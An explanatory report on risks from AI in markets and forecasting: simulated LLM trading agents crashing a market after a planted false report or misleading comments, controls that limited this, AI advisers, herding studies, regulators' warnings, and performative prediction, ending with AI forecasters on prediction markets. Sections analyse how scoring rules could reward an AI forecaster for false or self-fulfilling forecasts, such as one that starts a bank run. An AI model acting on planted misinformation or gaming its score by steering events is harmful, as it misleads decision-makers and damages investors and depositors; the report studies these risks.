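Ross and colleagues tested whether better models behave more alike by giving seven models 64 descriptions of a market. They varied the recent trend, the volatility, analysts' views and the gap between the share's price and its true value. They removed the part of each model's orders that the price gap explained, then correlated the remainders between models. Pairs of models that scored higher on general tests, which did not measure trading skill, had more strongly correlated remainders. Whether two models came from the same company made no significant difference.

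Seven models make 21 pairs, but each model appears in six of them, so the pairs are not independent and the result is less certain than the reported p-value of 0.001 suggests. The remainders are also not necessarily mistakes, as Ross and colleagues acknowledge. Two good traders might respond to the same analysts' views in the same sensible way.

The researchers next simulated a market in one stock over 100 rounds. The stock's true worth started at $100, jumped to $120 and later fell to $90. Some traders bought and sold at random, and the rest were copies of a single language model that received a rough estimate of the true worth. As the proportion of language-model traders rose, the price followed the true worth more closely. When they made up the whole market, the average gap between price and true worth was $1.33 with Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, $1.69 with Claude Haiku 4.5 and $2.10 with Claude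 Sonnet 4.6. Sonnet, the most capable of the three, had the largest gap because it placed smaller orders when the price was wrong.

False commentary reversed the benefit. In each round, every trader read eight comments claiming that the estimate was 25% to 30% too high. When all the traders were language models, the average gap grew to between five and seven times the gap with random traders alone. Only 42% of Sonnet's orders moved the price in the right direction, compared with 100% when the comments were harmless.

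This was a severe test because the false comments were unanimous, continued for all 100 rounds and included instructions to act on the lower figure, and no better-informed trader was there to take the other side. The experiment also doesn't fully support the paper's title, because every simulated market contained only one model, so Ross and colleagues never compared a market of similar traders with a market of different ones. They did find that more capable models behaved more alike when they answered separately, and that copies of one model did damage when they all read the same falsehood.

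### How many agents it takes to cause a crash

Wang and Saxena looked for the number of AI traders at which similar decisions cause a crash. They first gave three models a holding of 300 shares and a short description of recent prices. Some descriptions included an unsourced report that US regulators were investigating the company's accounts. DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash always sold when given the report, and GPT-5.6 Luna sold 77% of the time. When the models sold, they sold all or nearly all of the shares.

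The researchers also tested real hoaxes, including a false tweet that hackers posted from the Associated Press's account in 2013. Gemini sold in response to the original tweet 28% of the time, but 96% of the time when "the President" replaced Barack Obama's name. When it did not sell in response to the original, most of its replies mentioned the hack or called the tweet a hoax, so it probably remembered the event rather than judged the claim.

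Wang and Saxena then simulated an hour of trading in a share worth $100. Each AI agent manages 300 shares for one investor and makes a decision every four minutes, the delay they measured in a widely used published design. The agents buy and sell as often as the real models did in the same conditions. Other traders know what the share is worth and buy when it is cheap. Ten minutes in, the false report about the accounts reaches nearly all the agents. The table shows how often the price then fell by at least 5%, which Wang and Saxena count as a crash.

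| Agents using DeepSeek | Runs with a crash |
|---|---|
| 100 | 2% |
| 150 | 30% |
| 200 | 92% |
| 300 or more | 100% |

The speed of selling affects the price as much as the number of shares sold. For every dollar that the price falls below $100, the informed traders buy 80 shares a second. Someone who sells 120,000 shares evenly over ten minutes sells 200 a second, so the price should settle about 200/80, or $2.50, below $100. In the simulation, it fell by 2.6%. Four hundred agents who own the same 120,000 shares sell them within about four minutes, or roughly 470 a second, which should lower the price by almost $6. The simulated fall was larger, at 9.6%, because each agent sells its whole holding in one order and because prices in this market become more sensitive to sales as volatility rises.

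Agents built on the same model can deepen a drop in prices even without a false report if the model tends to sell when prices fall. DeepSeek often did so once its holding had lost money. Adding 400 DeepSeek agents deepened the 2.6% fall to 6.7%, and a 9.2% crash, about the size of the one that hit American shares in May 2010, to 17.3%. Luna never sold because of price changes alone, so its agents had no effect on either fall.

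### Which controls helped

The table shows the average size of the largest price fall in the hour, with 400 DeepSeek agents in every row except the first.

| Control | False report | Large ordinary sale | 2010-sized crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI agents | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| No control | 9.6% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| US exchanges' existing trading pause | 8.2% | 6.7% | 12.9% |
| Agents need a second source for news | 0.1% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
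| Agents stop trading after a 3% loss | 3.6% | 3.3% | 9.2% |
| Agents' orders freeze after a sharp fall | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |

The false report never triggered the exchange's trading pause. The pause depends on how far the price is from its average over the previous five minutes, and the agents' sales were spread over about four minutes, so the average fell along with the price. Requiring agents to confirm the report with a second source completely removed its effect, but only because no second outlet in the simulation copied the report. When half the agents received a false confirmation, the market crashed in 88% of runs.

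Freezing orders worked best overall. The freeze is a fixed rule that doesn't wait for a language model to respond. But it sometimes stops trading for no good reason. In an hour without any shock, it halted the 400 DeepSeek agents 0.6 times on average and a similar group of Gemini agents 2.4 times.

The loss limit helps only because it makes agents stop trading. Many investors instead use a stop-loss, which sells automatically once a holding has lost a set amount. When Wang and Saxena gave the agents a 3% stop-loss, the price fell by more than half in 400 of 450 simulated shocks. A stop-loss can protect one investor, but when all the agents had one, each sale triggered other agents' stop-losses, much as one fund's sales forced others to sell in 2007.

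All these results depend on the simulated market, which resembles the market for a thinly traded share. With 200 agents, doubling the number of informed traders cut crashes from 93% of runs to none, but with 400 agents every run still crashed. In markets two to ten times deeper, the number of agents needed for a crash rose roughly in proportion to the depth. Giving each agent its own schedule, with decisions between one and ten minutes apart, reduced crashes to 13% of runs with 400 agents, but 97% of runs with 600 agents still crashed.

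Faster agents made price shocks worse. When the agents decided every minute instead of every four minutes, the 2010-sized crash reached 35.9%. Mixing the three models reduced that crash from 17.3% to 12.8%, because a third of the agents used Luna and did not sell when prices fell. Mixing did nothing to prevent crashes after the false report, since all three models reacted to it in the same way.

The brokerage Robinhood reported more than 150,000 accounts with AI trading agents by September 2026. In a market five times as deep as the basic one, 1,500 agents, equal to about 1% of those accounts, were enough to cause a crash every time. But the agents would all have to use similar models and each hold about $30,000 of the same share.

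### AI advisers that sell for their clients

People who never trade through an AI agent may still let an AI adviser manage their savings. *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026) simulates advisers that manage 5% of a market of 20 large American companies. The advisers follow fixed rules and are not language models. Half the clients have a rule that reduces their shareholdings when prices become more volatile, and 30% have a rule that halves their holdings after a 15% loss. The advisers check these rules every day and trade immediately.

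Kohli measures how far the advisers' trading alone lowers the market over five days. In the worst 1% of cases, the market falls by at least 0.62% if the advisers manage 1% of it, 1.41% if they manage 5%, and 2.16% if they manage 15%. Older automated advisers, which review each client once a month and spread the reviews over different days, cause falls about half to two-thirds as large, even when they rate shares the same way.

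Using models from more companies made no difference to these falls. Kohli assumes that four-fifths of clients depend on one supplier, based on the market shares of consumer chatbots in September 2026. On that assumption, the advisers' opinions are equivalent to those of only about two independent investors. But most of these opinions are about which shares are better than others, so they move money from one company's shares to another's. The whole market falls when the rules make many clients reduce their shareholdings at the same time.

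| Measure | Change in the market-wide fall |
|---|---|
| Ten equally popular model suppliers | 0% (±5) |
| More personal advice | +3% (±3) |
| Trades spread over five days | −24% (±6) |
| A cap on the advisers' total daily trading | −35% (±4) |
| Different selling thresholds for different clients | −52% (±6) |
| Spreading, cap and different thresholds together | −63% (±4) |

The combined measures had no detectable cost to clients. Kohli also replayed the crash of 2020 with AI advisers managing 10% of the market. The advisers deepened the 39.7% fall by 8.6 percentage points without the combined measures and by 2.5 points with them. In a replay of 2008, they made the final fall slightly smaller because they sold early and bought back before prices reached their lowest point.

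Using several suppliers is good protection against a fault in one model but not against false news that misleads them all. When a supplier with 80% of clients gave them all a falsely pessimistic reading of the news for five days, the market fell by 1.05%. When one of ten equal-sized suppliers made the same mistake, the market fell by 0.19%. When every supplier made it, the market fell by 1.2% to 1.3%, however many suppliers there were.

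The margins of error in the table reflect only differences between simulation runs, not uncertainty about the assumptions. The most important assumption is that advisers sell by rule and rarely because of a general opinion about the market. A language model free to decide when to sell might conclude that all shares will fall, and advisers with similar opinions would then directly cause a market-wide sell-off.

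### Evidence that AI traders herd less than people

Traders herd when they copy others instead of using their own information. In classic experiments, people decide one after another whether to buy an asset. Each has a private clue and can see what the earlier people chose. Suppose each clue is right 70% of the time, the asset is equally likely to be good or bad, and the first two people followed their clues and bought. The third has a clue against buying. Two clues for and one against leave a 70% chance that the asset is good, so the third person should buy too. Everyone after that is in the same position, and the group can go on buying a bad asset because the first two clues were wrong.

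In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Federal Reserve economists Hansen and Lee (2025) ran herding experiments on language models. The models relied more on their private information than people do and paid less attention to what others did. Hansen and Lee conclude that AI investment advice could lead to fewer bubbles. But telling the models to maximise profit could make them herd when herding was profitable. People who set up trading agents are likely to give them that instruction.

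Each participant in these experiments received a separate clue, so the low herding doesn't rule out a repeat of August 2007. Trading agents that read the same news can place the same orders without watching each other. One false report gave all of Wang and Saxena's agents the same reason to sell, and they crashed the market even though they couldn't see each other's trades.

Studies of simulated markets differ on how closely AI traders resemble human ones. *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) found that language models mostly traded close to a share's true worth and produced weaker bubbles than people do, and that most of them predicted prices more accurately than people. In *Can Generative AI agents behave like humans?* (2025), markets of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 traders responded to price changes much as human markets do, settling quickly when high forecasts pushed the price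 down and slowly when they pushed it up. *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026) reports that AI traders reproduced the habits of human investors, which measurably affected market stability, but that changing their instructions could make the market steadier.

In both 2025 papers, language models varied less than people in their strategies or their results. A market of such traders could be calmer than a human one on most days but more likely to move all at once when the traders are wrong.

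### What regulators have said

Barr (2025), then the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, warned in his speech *Artificial Intelligence* that the technology might encourage traders to herd and concentrate risk, which could make markets more volatile, according to Treasury & Risk's *AI's Speed Presents Risks to Financial Markets* (2025).

Four other authorities have also identified herding and concentration as ways AI could threaten financial stability. Kohli cites 2024 reports by the International Monetary Fund and the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, and 2025 reports by the Bank of England and the International Organization of Securities Commissions. Ross and colleagues cite a December 2025 report for the European Systemic Risk Board to support the point that institutions with similar models may behave more alike and become harder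 to supervise.

The warnings became more specific in 2026. Wang and Saxena report that the Bank of England said publicly mid-year that autonomous AI agents could trigger a market meltdown. In June, Democrats on the US House Financial Services Committee sent the chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission 13 questions about AI trading agents, including whether the agents' decisions were correlated.

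The market for models is concentrated: Kohli cites an estimate by the investment firm Menlo Ventures that three suppliers received 88% of companies' spending on access to language models in 2025. But if Kohli's simulation is right, persuading banks and brokers to use more suppliers would not prevent a general sell-off, and regulators would do better to limit how quickly AI agents can sell and how similar their selling rules are.

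Some of the necessary rules already exist. American brokers must block orders that exceed preset limits, and the European Union requires firms that trade by algorithm to be able to cancel all their outstanding orders at once. Wang and Saxena examined 15 published designs for AI trading agents and found that none described a way to halt trading without first waiting for a language model. A broker's limits would still apply to an agent built from one of these designs, but they cap each account separately, and each agent in the simulated crashes sold only 300 shares.

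None of these studies identifies a real market crash caused by traders who shared a language model. Their historical examples, such as the sell-offs of 1987, 2007 and 2010, involve simpler programs. A small event might also go unnoticed. Kohli notes that large-scale data on trading by AI agents do not yet exist. In the simulation, advisers who managed 15% of the market raised its yearly volatility only from 19.5% to 19.7%. To trace a sudden fall to a shared model, investigators would need to know which model had produced each order.

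## Forecasts that change what they predict

Researchers call a forecast performative if people change the chance of the event it predicts by acting on it. For example, traders who act on a forecast can move a price. A government that acts on a forecast of an epidemic can stop the epidemic, which will make the forecast look wrong.

When a forecast affects the outcome, sometimes no correct forecast exists, however skilled the forecaster. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025) show this with an example in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*. Suppose an AI forecaster publishes the chance of a large outbreak, and the government imposes restrictions if the forecast exceeds 50%. Restrictions always prevent the outbreak, which is otherwise certain. Any forecast above 50% therefore makes the true chance zero, while any other forecast makes it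 100%.

Real governments respond less mechanically. Suppose restrictions cut the chance of an outbreak from 80% to 20%, and the probability that the government imposes them equals the forecast, f:

Chance of an outbreak = 0.8 × (1 − f) + 0.2 × f = 0.8 − 0.6f

A forecaster who ignores the government's response will publish 80%, which lowers the chance to 32%. One who accounts for the response can look for a forecast that is still accurate after publication. Solving f = 0.8 − 0.6f gives f = 0.5, so 50% is the only such forecast.

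A consistent forecast exists here because the response is gradual. Economists showed in the 1950s that a yes-or-no question always has at least one consistent forecast if the chance of the event changes smoothly with the forecast. The 50% rule doesn't meet this condition, because raising the forecast from 50% to 51% changes the outcome completely.

### When two forecasts would both be right

A bank run has the opposite problem, because more than one forecast can be correct. Suppose a bank has a 10% chance of failing if its depositors stay calm and a 90% chance if they rush to withdraw their money, and they rush when the published forecast of failure is above 50%. A forecast of 10% would then be correct, and so would a forecast of 90%.

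A forecaster can't use accuracy to choose which of the two forecasts to publish, so the choice depends on which outcome is better. Over many such banks, both forecasts would be perfectly calibrated and have an expected Brier score of 0.09 (lower is better), but nine times as many banks would fail if the second were published.

Hospitals face a similar problem. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) describes models that estimate whether a patient will die. If a high estimate leads doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment, the patient's death makes the model look accurate. Other models predict which patients will soon return to hospital. If extra care from staff keeps those patients well, the prediction counts as an error even though it was useful.

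LSE's *How models change the world and what we should do about it* (2021) suggests also judging epidemic models by how well they influence the public and policymakers. It compares them to a doctor who warns a patient that he will die within ten years unless he stops drinking and smoking. If the patient stops and lives longer, nobody blames the doctor. But rewarding forecasters for the effects of their forecasts would give them a reason to exaggerate, and readers would no longer know whether a stated probability of 80% was the forecaster's real estimate.

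### Retraining on outcomes the model has changed

Developers usually assume that a model doesn't affect the data they use to train and test it. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, drop that assumption. They write D(θ) for the distribution of data that results when people use a model with settings θ, and they define two goals:

- A model is stable if no other settings would have a lower expected error on the data that this model produces. Retraining would leave it unchanged.
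- A model is optimal if it has the lowest expected error when each model is judged on the data that it produces itself.

In the epidemic example, a forecast of 50% is both stable and optimal under the Brier score. Perdomo and colleagues use a biased coin to show that the stable and optimal forecasts can differ. With one choice of numbers, the chance of heads is 0.6 + 0.2f, where f is the forecast probability of heads. The stable forecast is 75%, which has an expected Brier score of 0.1875. The optimal forecast is about 83%, which raises the chance of heads to only about 77%. The forecaster knows that this forecast is almost seven points too high, but its expected score is slightly better (lower), at 0.183, because it makes the coin more predictable.

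When a model's errors grow, developers usually retrain it on newer data. If the epidemic forecaster starts at 80% and always replaces its forecast with the latest observed frequency of outbreaks, its forecasts will go from 80% to 32%, 61%, 44% and 54%, and gradually settle at 50%. If the response to forecasts is stronger, so that a forecast f leads to an outbreak chance of, for example, 1.1 − 1.2f (kept between 0 and 1), the consistent forecast is still 50%. But a forecaster that starts at 60% will then move to 38%, 64% and 33%, with the swings growing until it alternates between 0% and 100%.

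Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining settles on a single stable model if:

ε < γ / β

Here ε measures how strongly the data respond to a change in the model, while γ and β describe the shape of the error measure. For a single probability scored with the Brier score, γ and β are equal, so the condition requires that a one-point change in the forecast change the chance of the event by less than one point. The change is 0.6 points in the first epidemic example and 1.2 points in the second.

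*Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) studies responses too strong for this guarantee. It describes earlier work in which learning methods settled on a random mixture of models instead of a single one. Under the 50% rule, for example, a forecaster could publish 50% in half of all cities and 51% in the rest. Half the cities would have outbreaks, so the forecasts would be about right on average, but each would be badly wrong and of little use to its city.

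### Why more users mean a stronger response

In the epidemic example, the forecast lowers the chance of an outbreak by up to 60 percentage points if everyone who could respond relies on it. The table is based on the assumption that the response shrinks in proportion when fewer people rely on the forecast.

| Share who rely on the forecast | Chance of an outbreak after a forecast of 80% | Consistent forecast |
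|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75% | 75% |
| 50% | 56% | 62% |
| 100% | 32% | 50% |

A forecaster that ignores its own influence will be wrong by five points while it has few users, but by 48 points once everyone relies on it. Its early record therefore can't show how accurate it will be later.

*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste et al., 2026) gives the example of a navigation system that predicts the fastest route home from a concert. The prediction helps if only a few drivers follow it, but if most of the crowd does, the route becomes congested and is no longer the fastest.

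Sharing a forecaster can also make the response more abrupt. If a hundred city governments have different forecasts and different thresholds for imposing restrictions, a small rise in risk will lead only a few of them to act. If they all see the same forecast and follow the same AI advice about when to act, they will all impose restrictions at once. Their combined response then resembles the 50% rule, under which no forecast is right. Shared signals can also make trading agents sell at the same time.

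### Epidemic projections in 2020

In March 2020, researchers at Imperial College London projected that 81% of people in Britain and the United States would catch COVID-19 if governments imposed no controls and people did not change their behaviour. Conversable Economist's *Revisiting March 2020* (2020) points out that the researchers called that condition unlikely.

Imperial's projections of millions of deaths may have helped to prevent those deaths. According to *A note on the effects of epidemic forecasts on epidemic dynamics*, neither country took significant national action until after Imperial published them, and the epidemic then departed from the worst case. But signs of the epidemic were widespread by then, so the governments might have acted anyway. *Predictions, Uncertainty, and Collective Epistemic Work* traces how competing projections, including some by Sweden's public health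 agency, influenced decisions in early 2020. Such histories are good evidence that officials used projections, but they can't show how many infections were prevented as a result.

A missed forecast is also poor evidence that people reacted to it. In *Forecasting for COVID-19 has failed*, Ioannidis, Cripps and Tanner (2020) attribute the failures to poor data, wrong assumptions and groupthink, among other causes. The philosopher Eric Winsberg argues that Imperial's models seem to have been too pessimistic even for places with mild restrictions, such as Florida. Comparing forecasts with outcomes in such places is a useful check, because otherwise a modeller could excuse any overestimate by claiming that the warning had worked. The check is not conclusive, since many people in Florida may have stayed at home by choice.

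*Frequent and unpredictable changes in COVID-19 policies and restrictions reduce the accuracy of model forecasts*, according to the title of another study. This supports the claim in the epidemic example that policy changes the outcome, but not the claim that the forecast changes policy.

Evidence about individuals is mixed. *Evidence for Behavioral Autorepression in Covid-19 Epidemiological Dynamics* (Lewis, Pablo and colleagues, 2024) reports signs that people changed their behaviour as the epidemic grew worse, though they may have been reacting to the illness around them rather than to forecasts. *Are Fear Campaigns Effective for Increasing Adherence to COVID-Related Mitigation Measures?* describes three Australian studies in which frightening articles made participants feel more threatened but apparently did not change their intentions. However, Australia had little transmission in 2020,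 and the articles competed with heavy news coverage.

Forecasts that influence behaviour also make planning harder. *Performative paternalism* points out that officials use forecasts to decide how many critical care beds they will need, but a forecast of a shortage may make the public more careful. One published forecast can't serve both a hospital, which needs to know how many patients will arrive after people have reacted, and a government deciding whether to act, which needs to know what will happen if nobody acts.

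These examples involve epidemic models, not AI forecasters. AFP did not identify any policy that Mantic's work for the British government had changed.

### Election forecasts and turnout

Election forecasts could affect results by persuading people that their votes won't matter. *Projecting Confidence* (Westwood, Messing and Lelkes, 2020) reports two experiments that tested this. In the first, 4,151 Americans read about an imaginary Senate race. Some saw a projected vote share for their preferred candidate, some saw the equivalent chance of winning, and others saw both. A 55% share of the vote corresponded to an 87% chance of winning.

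| What participants saw | Vote share they expected | Chance of winning they estimated |
|---|---|---|
| 55% of the vote | 56.5% | 59.6% |
| 87% chance of winning | 64.6% | 69.9% |

The probability made a fairly close race look like a landslide. Some participants confused the probability with the vote share. Of those who saw only a probability, 8.6% gave almost the same number when asked to estimate the vote share. But seeing a probability made no clear difference to whether people said they would vote, since about 93% said they would regardless of what they had seen.

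In the second experiment, Westwood and colleagues gave 1,171 people $15 each and randomly assigned them to a team in each of five simulated elections. Voting cost $1. Participants gained $2 if their team won and lost $2 if it lost. Before deciding whether to vote, they saw a projected vote share and a chance of winning.

Participants voted less when the chance of winning was further from 50%. Voting fell by 3.4 percentage points (95% interval 1.8 to 5.1) when the chance was 70% or 30%, and by 6.9 points (3.6 to 10.2) when it was 90% or 10%. Changes in the projected vote share had no detectable effect.

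Nate Silver, who founded the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight, objected that the participants had been underconfident, not overconfident. The statistician Andrew Gelman, in Statistical Modeling's *So what about that claim that probabilistic election forecasts depress voter turnout* (2020), saw no evidence for Silver's claim. But in the first experiment, people who saw an 87% chance estimated it at only 69.9%, which supports Silver on one point. They could still have been less inclined to vote, because they expected their candidate to win by a wide margin.

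Oleg Urminsky, who had run similar studies with Lucy Shen, replied to Gelman that four of their studies, with 854 participants in total, had found no significant effect on people's intention to vote (p = 0.13). One of Westwood's team answered that a survey can't detect much of a drop when almost everyone says they will vote. This is a reasonable defence of the game, but paying a $1 fee in an online game is very different from queuing at a polling station.

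Field experiments are more realistic. In *One in a Million*, Gerber, Hoffman and colleagues (2017) showed American voters different polls before the 2010 elections for governor and checked official records to see who voted. The polls changed people's beliefs about how close the race was but not whether they voted. In 2014, the researchers sent postcards to about 80,000 households and analysed more than 1.38 million voters, including those who received no postcard. They could rule out a close poll raising turnout by more than 0.8 percentage points compared with a one-sided poll.

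This is strong evidence that polls have little effect on turnout, though many people may not have read the postcards. It is consistent with the game, where projected vote shares also had no detectable effect. To settle whether probabilities affect turnout differently, researchers would need to run a similar field experiment with probabilities instead of polls.

Lower turnout also doesn't change who wins if both sides lose votes equally. Participants in the game responded similarly whether their team was ahead or behind, but Westwood and colleagues argue that the effect in 2016 may have been uneven because the websites that published probabilities had mostly left-leaning audiences.

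A rough calculation shows how uneven the effect would have to be to change a result. Suppose two candidates have equal support and 60% of each side would normally vote. If an extra tenth of one side reads a forecast of 90% and becomes 6.9 points less likely to vote, that side's turnout drops to 59.3% and it loses by about 0.6% of the vote. In 2016, Hillary Clinton lost Michigan by 0.2%, Pennsylvania by 0.7% and Wisconsin by 0.8%. An effect as large as the one in the game could decide a close state, but one a tenth as large almost certainly would not.

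An error in 2018 gave clearer evidence that people with money at stake follow election forecasts. On election night, FiveThirtyEight's live forecast handled partial results badly and briefly gave the Republicans about a 60% chance of keeping the House of Representatives. Their odds on the betting site PredictIt rose above 50%, and yields on US government bonds rose by 0.02 to 0.04 percentage points. The mistaken forecast seems to have moved both markets, though it came too late to affect many votes.

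### Conditional forecasts

A forecaster could publish two forecasts of an outbreak instead of one, giving an 80% chance without restrictions and a 20% chance with them. In the epidemic example, both are correct whatever the government does. This also works under the 50% rule, where no single forecast is correct. The correct pair there is 100% without restrictions and 0% with them.

Boeken and colleagues prove that this works in general if the condition covers every route by which the forecast can affect the outcome. A condition about government restrictions doesn't cover people who read the forecast and choose to stay at home. If the published forecast gives an 80% chance of an outbreak without restrictions, and these people lower that chance to 60%, the forecast is wrong.

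Imperial's projection assumed no controls and no change in behaviour, which covered both routes by which a forecast can change the outcome. Those conditions were unrealistic, so nobody could properly check the 81% figure. AI forecasters have a weak record on conditional forecasts, which also have to separate the effects of a policy from the reasons for adopting it.

In the bank example, a forecaster could correctly report that the bank has a 90% chance of failing if depositors rush to withdraw and a 10% chance if they don't. Depositors who read this conditional forecast may decide to withdraw before the others do, which can start the run.

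### Delaying or restricting publication

A forecast that nobody sees can't affect the outcome, so developers could test accuracy without this complication by keeping some forecasts secret until the questions resolve. Comparing those cases with similar ones where people saw the forecast would also show how much publication changes events. *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) likewise defines the effect of a prediction system by comparing outcomes with and without it. It points out that Perdomo and colleagues' framework doesn't include the case without a system.

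A secret warning can't prevent an epidemic. Showing the forecast only to the government would not make it less performative, because the government's response is what changes the outcome. Restricted publication works better for the bank, because a regulator could act on the forecast without depositors knowing about it, at least until someone leaks it. But AI forecasters weaken this protection, because any depositor can buy their own forecast for a few dollars.

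Forecasters can also limit themselves to the near future. Boeken and colleagues cite a group of COVID-19 forecasters who chose horizons short enough that new restrictions would have little effect. Such forecasts can help hospitals prepare, but they come too late to help a government prevent the outbreak.

### Rewards that encourage false forecasts

A forecaster may score better by publishing a false conditional forecast even when a correct one exists. In an example that Boeken and colleagues adapt from earlier work, a decision-maker chooses whichever of two options is forecast as more likely to succeed. For instance, a company might have to choose between product A, which has a 50% chance of success, and product B, which has a 25% chance.

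| Forecast for A | Forecast for B | Product launched | True chance of success | Expected Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | A | 50% | 0.25 |
| 20% | 25% | B | 25% | 0.19 |

The false forecast halves the company's chance of success but improves the forecaster's score, because B's outcome is easier to predict. Nobody discovers that the 20% was false, since the company never launches A.

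Boeken and colleagues offer two solutions. In the first, the company pays the forecaster mainly for how well the decision turns out, with a smaller bonus for accuracy. The honest forecaster would earn more here, because A succeeds twice as often. But the bonus must be small enough that the forecaster can't gain by steering the company to a worse decision, so the company has to know the smallest possible difference in value between its options.

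The second solution subtracts the part of the score that comes from the event's unpredictability, p(1 − p), where p is the true chance:

Honest forecast: 0.25 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0

False forecast: 0.1875 − 0.25 × 0.75 = 0

The false forecast no longer has an advantage, but it has no disadvantage either, because the score still ignores the forecast for the product the company didn't launch. The company also has to estimate p, which requires at least two outcomes from comparable cases. A company may have these outcomes for routine products, but a government facing a new pandemic does not.

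Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) study unconditional forecasts in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*. They show that if a forecast's influence is limited, a suitable scoring rule can make the best-scoring forecast of a yes-or-no event as close as desired to a consistent one, but they prove that this is impossible for questions with more than two outcomes. Chan (2022) also constructs rules for yes-or-no questions that remove the incentive to manipulate events, in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*.

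Rubi Hudson proposed another approach, which scores competing forecasters against each other. Making the event more predictable helps all of them equally, so it gives none an advantage. A forecaster who exaggerates also loses to a rival who publishes the true chance.

### Whether AI forecasters would learn to do this

An AI forecaster could favour forecasts that start bank runs without aiming to cause them, because the Brier score rewards predictability whether the predictable outcome is good or bad. If the two correct forecasts in the bank example were 10% and 95%, their expected scores would be 0.09 and 0.0475. A system that chose the forecast with the best (lowest) score would publish 95%, and the bank would probably fail. If the correct forecasts were 3% and 90%, the same system would publish 3%, with an expected score of 0.029, and help to keep the bank open.

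This can happen only if the system is rewarded for forecasts that affected events. Training on past questions doesn't provide such rewards, because the outcomes were already settled. Ordinary retraining on new outcomes also treats each batch of data as fixed. If a forecaster publishes a 10% chance of failure for such banks, 10% of them will fail, and retraining will not move its forecast to 95%.

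The risk is greater if developers train a system by publishing different forecasts, waiting for the results and reinforcing whatever scored best. Customers' choices could have a similar effect without such training. If one company's AI tends to publish 95% and another's 10%, customers who choose by Brier score will prefer the first, even though neither system learned to influence anything.

The incentive to publish a false forecast is also small when a forecaster has little influence. In the coin example, each extra point in the forecast raises the chance of heads by 0.2 points, and the best-scoring forecast is 83% while the consistent one is 75%. If the chance of heads is instead 0.6 + 0.02f, each extra point raises it by only 0.02 points, and the two forecasts are 61.5% and 61.2%. The incentive therefore grows as more people act on the system's forecasts.

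## AI forecasters that bet on prediction markets

On a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. A price of 40 cents represents a 40% chance of the event (Pew Research Center, *Trading volume on prediction markets has soared in recent months*, 2026). Someone who thinks the chance is 50% expects to make 10 cents on each contract bought at that price, and their buying pushes the price up. Someone who thinks it is 30% sells, which pushes the price down. People who bet more money therefore have more influence on the price, whether or not they know more.

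The two largest prediction markets are Kalshi, which the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) regulates, and Polymarket, which does most of its business offshore. Their combined monthly volume rose from less than $5 billion in September 2025 to about $24 billion in April 2026, much of it on sports. An AI forecaster's bets on these sites help set prices that other people read as forecasts.

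### What AI traders have earned

Theo Summer, a co-founder of Preseen, used AI tools to turn $35 into about $1.9 million on Kalshi in seven months, according to The Straits Times. The Hindustan Times gives the total as $1.94 million and calls it the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history. Neither article reports how many bets he made, how much he staked on each, or how often he overruled the AI.

Luck alone would rarely produce such a result. If every bet is fairly priced, no betting strategy has more than about a 1 in 55,000 chance of turning $35 into $1.94 million (35 / 1,940,000). If a million people tried, we would expect at most about 18 to succeed without any skill. Far fewer people have probably tried, and Preseen's bots have also done well in Metaculus tournaments, so luck is unlikely to be the whole explanation. But people who lost their $35 have little reason to tell a journalist,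 so the story is a poor guide to what other AI traders can expect.

Summer doesn't expect to repeat that return either. When Astral Codex Ten asked the founder behind the $35 bet whether he could do so again, he said that his AI had already taken most of the easy money on Kalshi and that people with similar AIs were starting to compete for the rest.

FutureSearch's portfolio on Kalshi, which started with $100,000 in June, had gained 6% by September. The company publishes its positions, so outsiders can check them. A gain of this size is weak evidence of skill, because someone with no skill who placed 100 unrelated bets of $1,000 at even odds would make at least $6,000 about 31% of the time.

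Most people who bet on these markets lose money. Silverman, Popper and Patino, in *Most prediction market traders are losing money while bots rack up gains*, analysed every Polymarket account active since the start of 2025. More than 100,000 accounts had lost at least $1,000, almost twice as many as had made that much. Bots made $131 million as a group, but most of them lost money too, and 823 accounts made most of the profit.

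### Most trading bots are not AI forecasters

Silverman and colleagues used a definition from Joshua Della Vedova of the University of San Diego's business school, who counts an account as a bot if it averages at least 50 trades per active day or makes at least 1,000 trades in total. By his figures, bots account for more than 80% of the volume in Polymarket's smallest markets, those with less than $10,000 in trades (Money.bg's *Пазарите за прогнози привличат все повече инвеститори*). However, volume is an unreliable measure. Researchers at Columbia University estimated that an average of 25% of Polymarket's trading over three years was artificial, with users rapidly buying and selling the same contracts (Bloomberg's *Polymarket Volume Inflated by ‘Artificial’ Activity, Study Finds* (2025)).

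Della Vedova also studied how the bots make money. The table gives his results, as summarised in Quantpedia's *Who Profits from Prediction Markets?*.

| | Bots | Retail traders |
|---|---|---|
| Bets on the correct side | 49.9% | 51.3% |
| Time between buying and the outcome | More than 8 days | About 3 days |
| Overall result | $133 million profit | Loss |

The bots were no better than chance at picking the right side, but they bought earlier and at better prices. If a contract pays $1, a trader who buys at 50 cents and wins 55% of the time makes an average of 5 cents per contract, while one who waits until the price is 85 cents has to win 85% of the time to break even.

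Some bots can trade on prediction markets without forecasting anything. Finance Magnates' *Prediction Markets Are Turning Into a Bot Playground* describes one that bet on cryptocurrency prices over 15-minute periods. It tracked prices on the main cryptocurrency exchanges and bought on Polymarket whenever the odds there lagged behind those prices.

Counting trades therefore can't measure how much AI forecasters bet. A language model that researches ten questions a day and bets on each would count as a person until it had made 1,000 trades, which would take more than three months. A simple program that trades hundreds of times a day on price differences between two websites would count as a bot from the start. The share of trading that comes from AI forecasters is unknown.

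### One report counted three times

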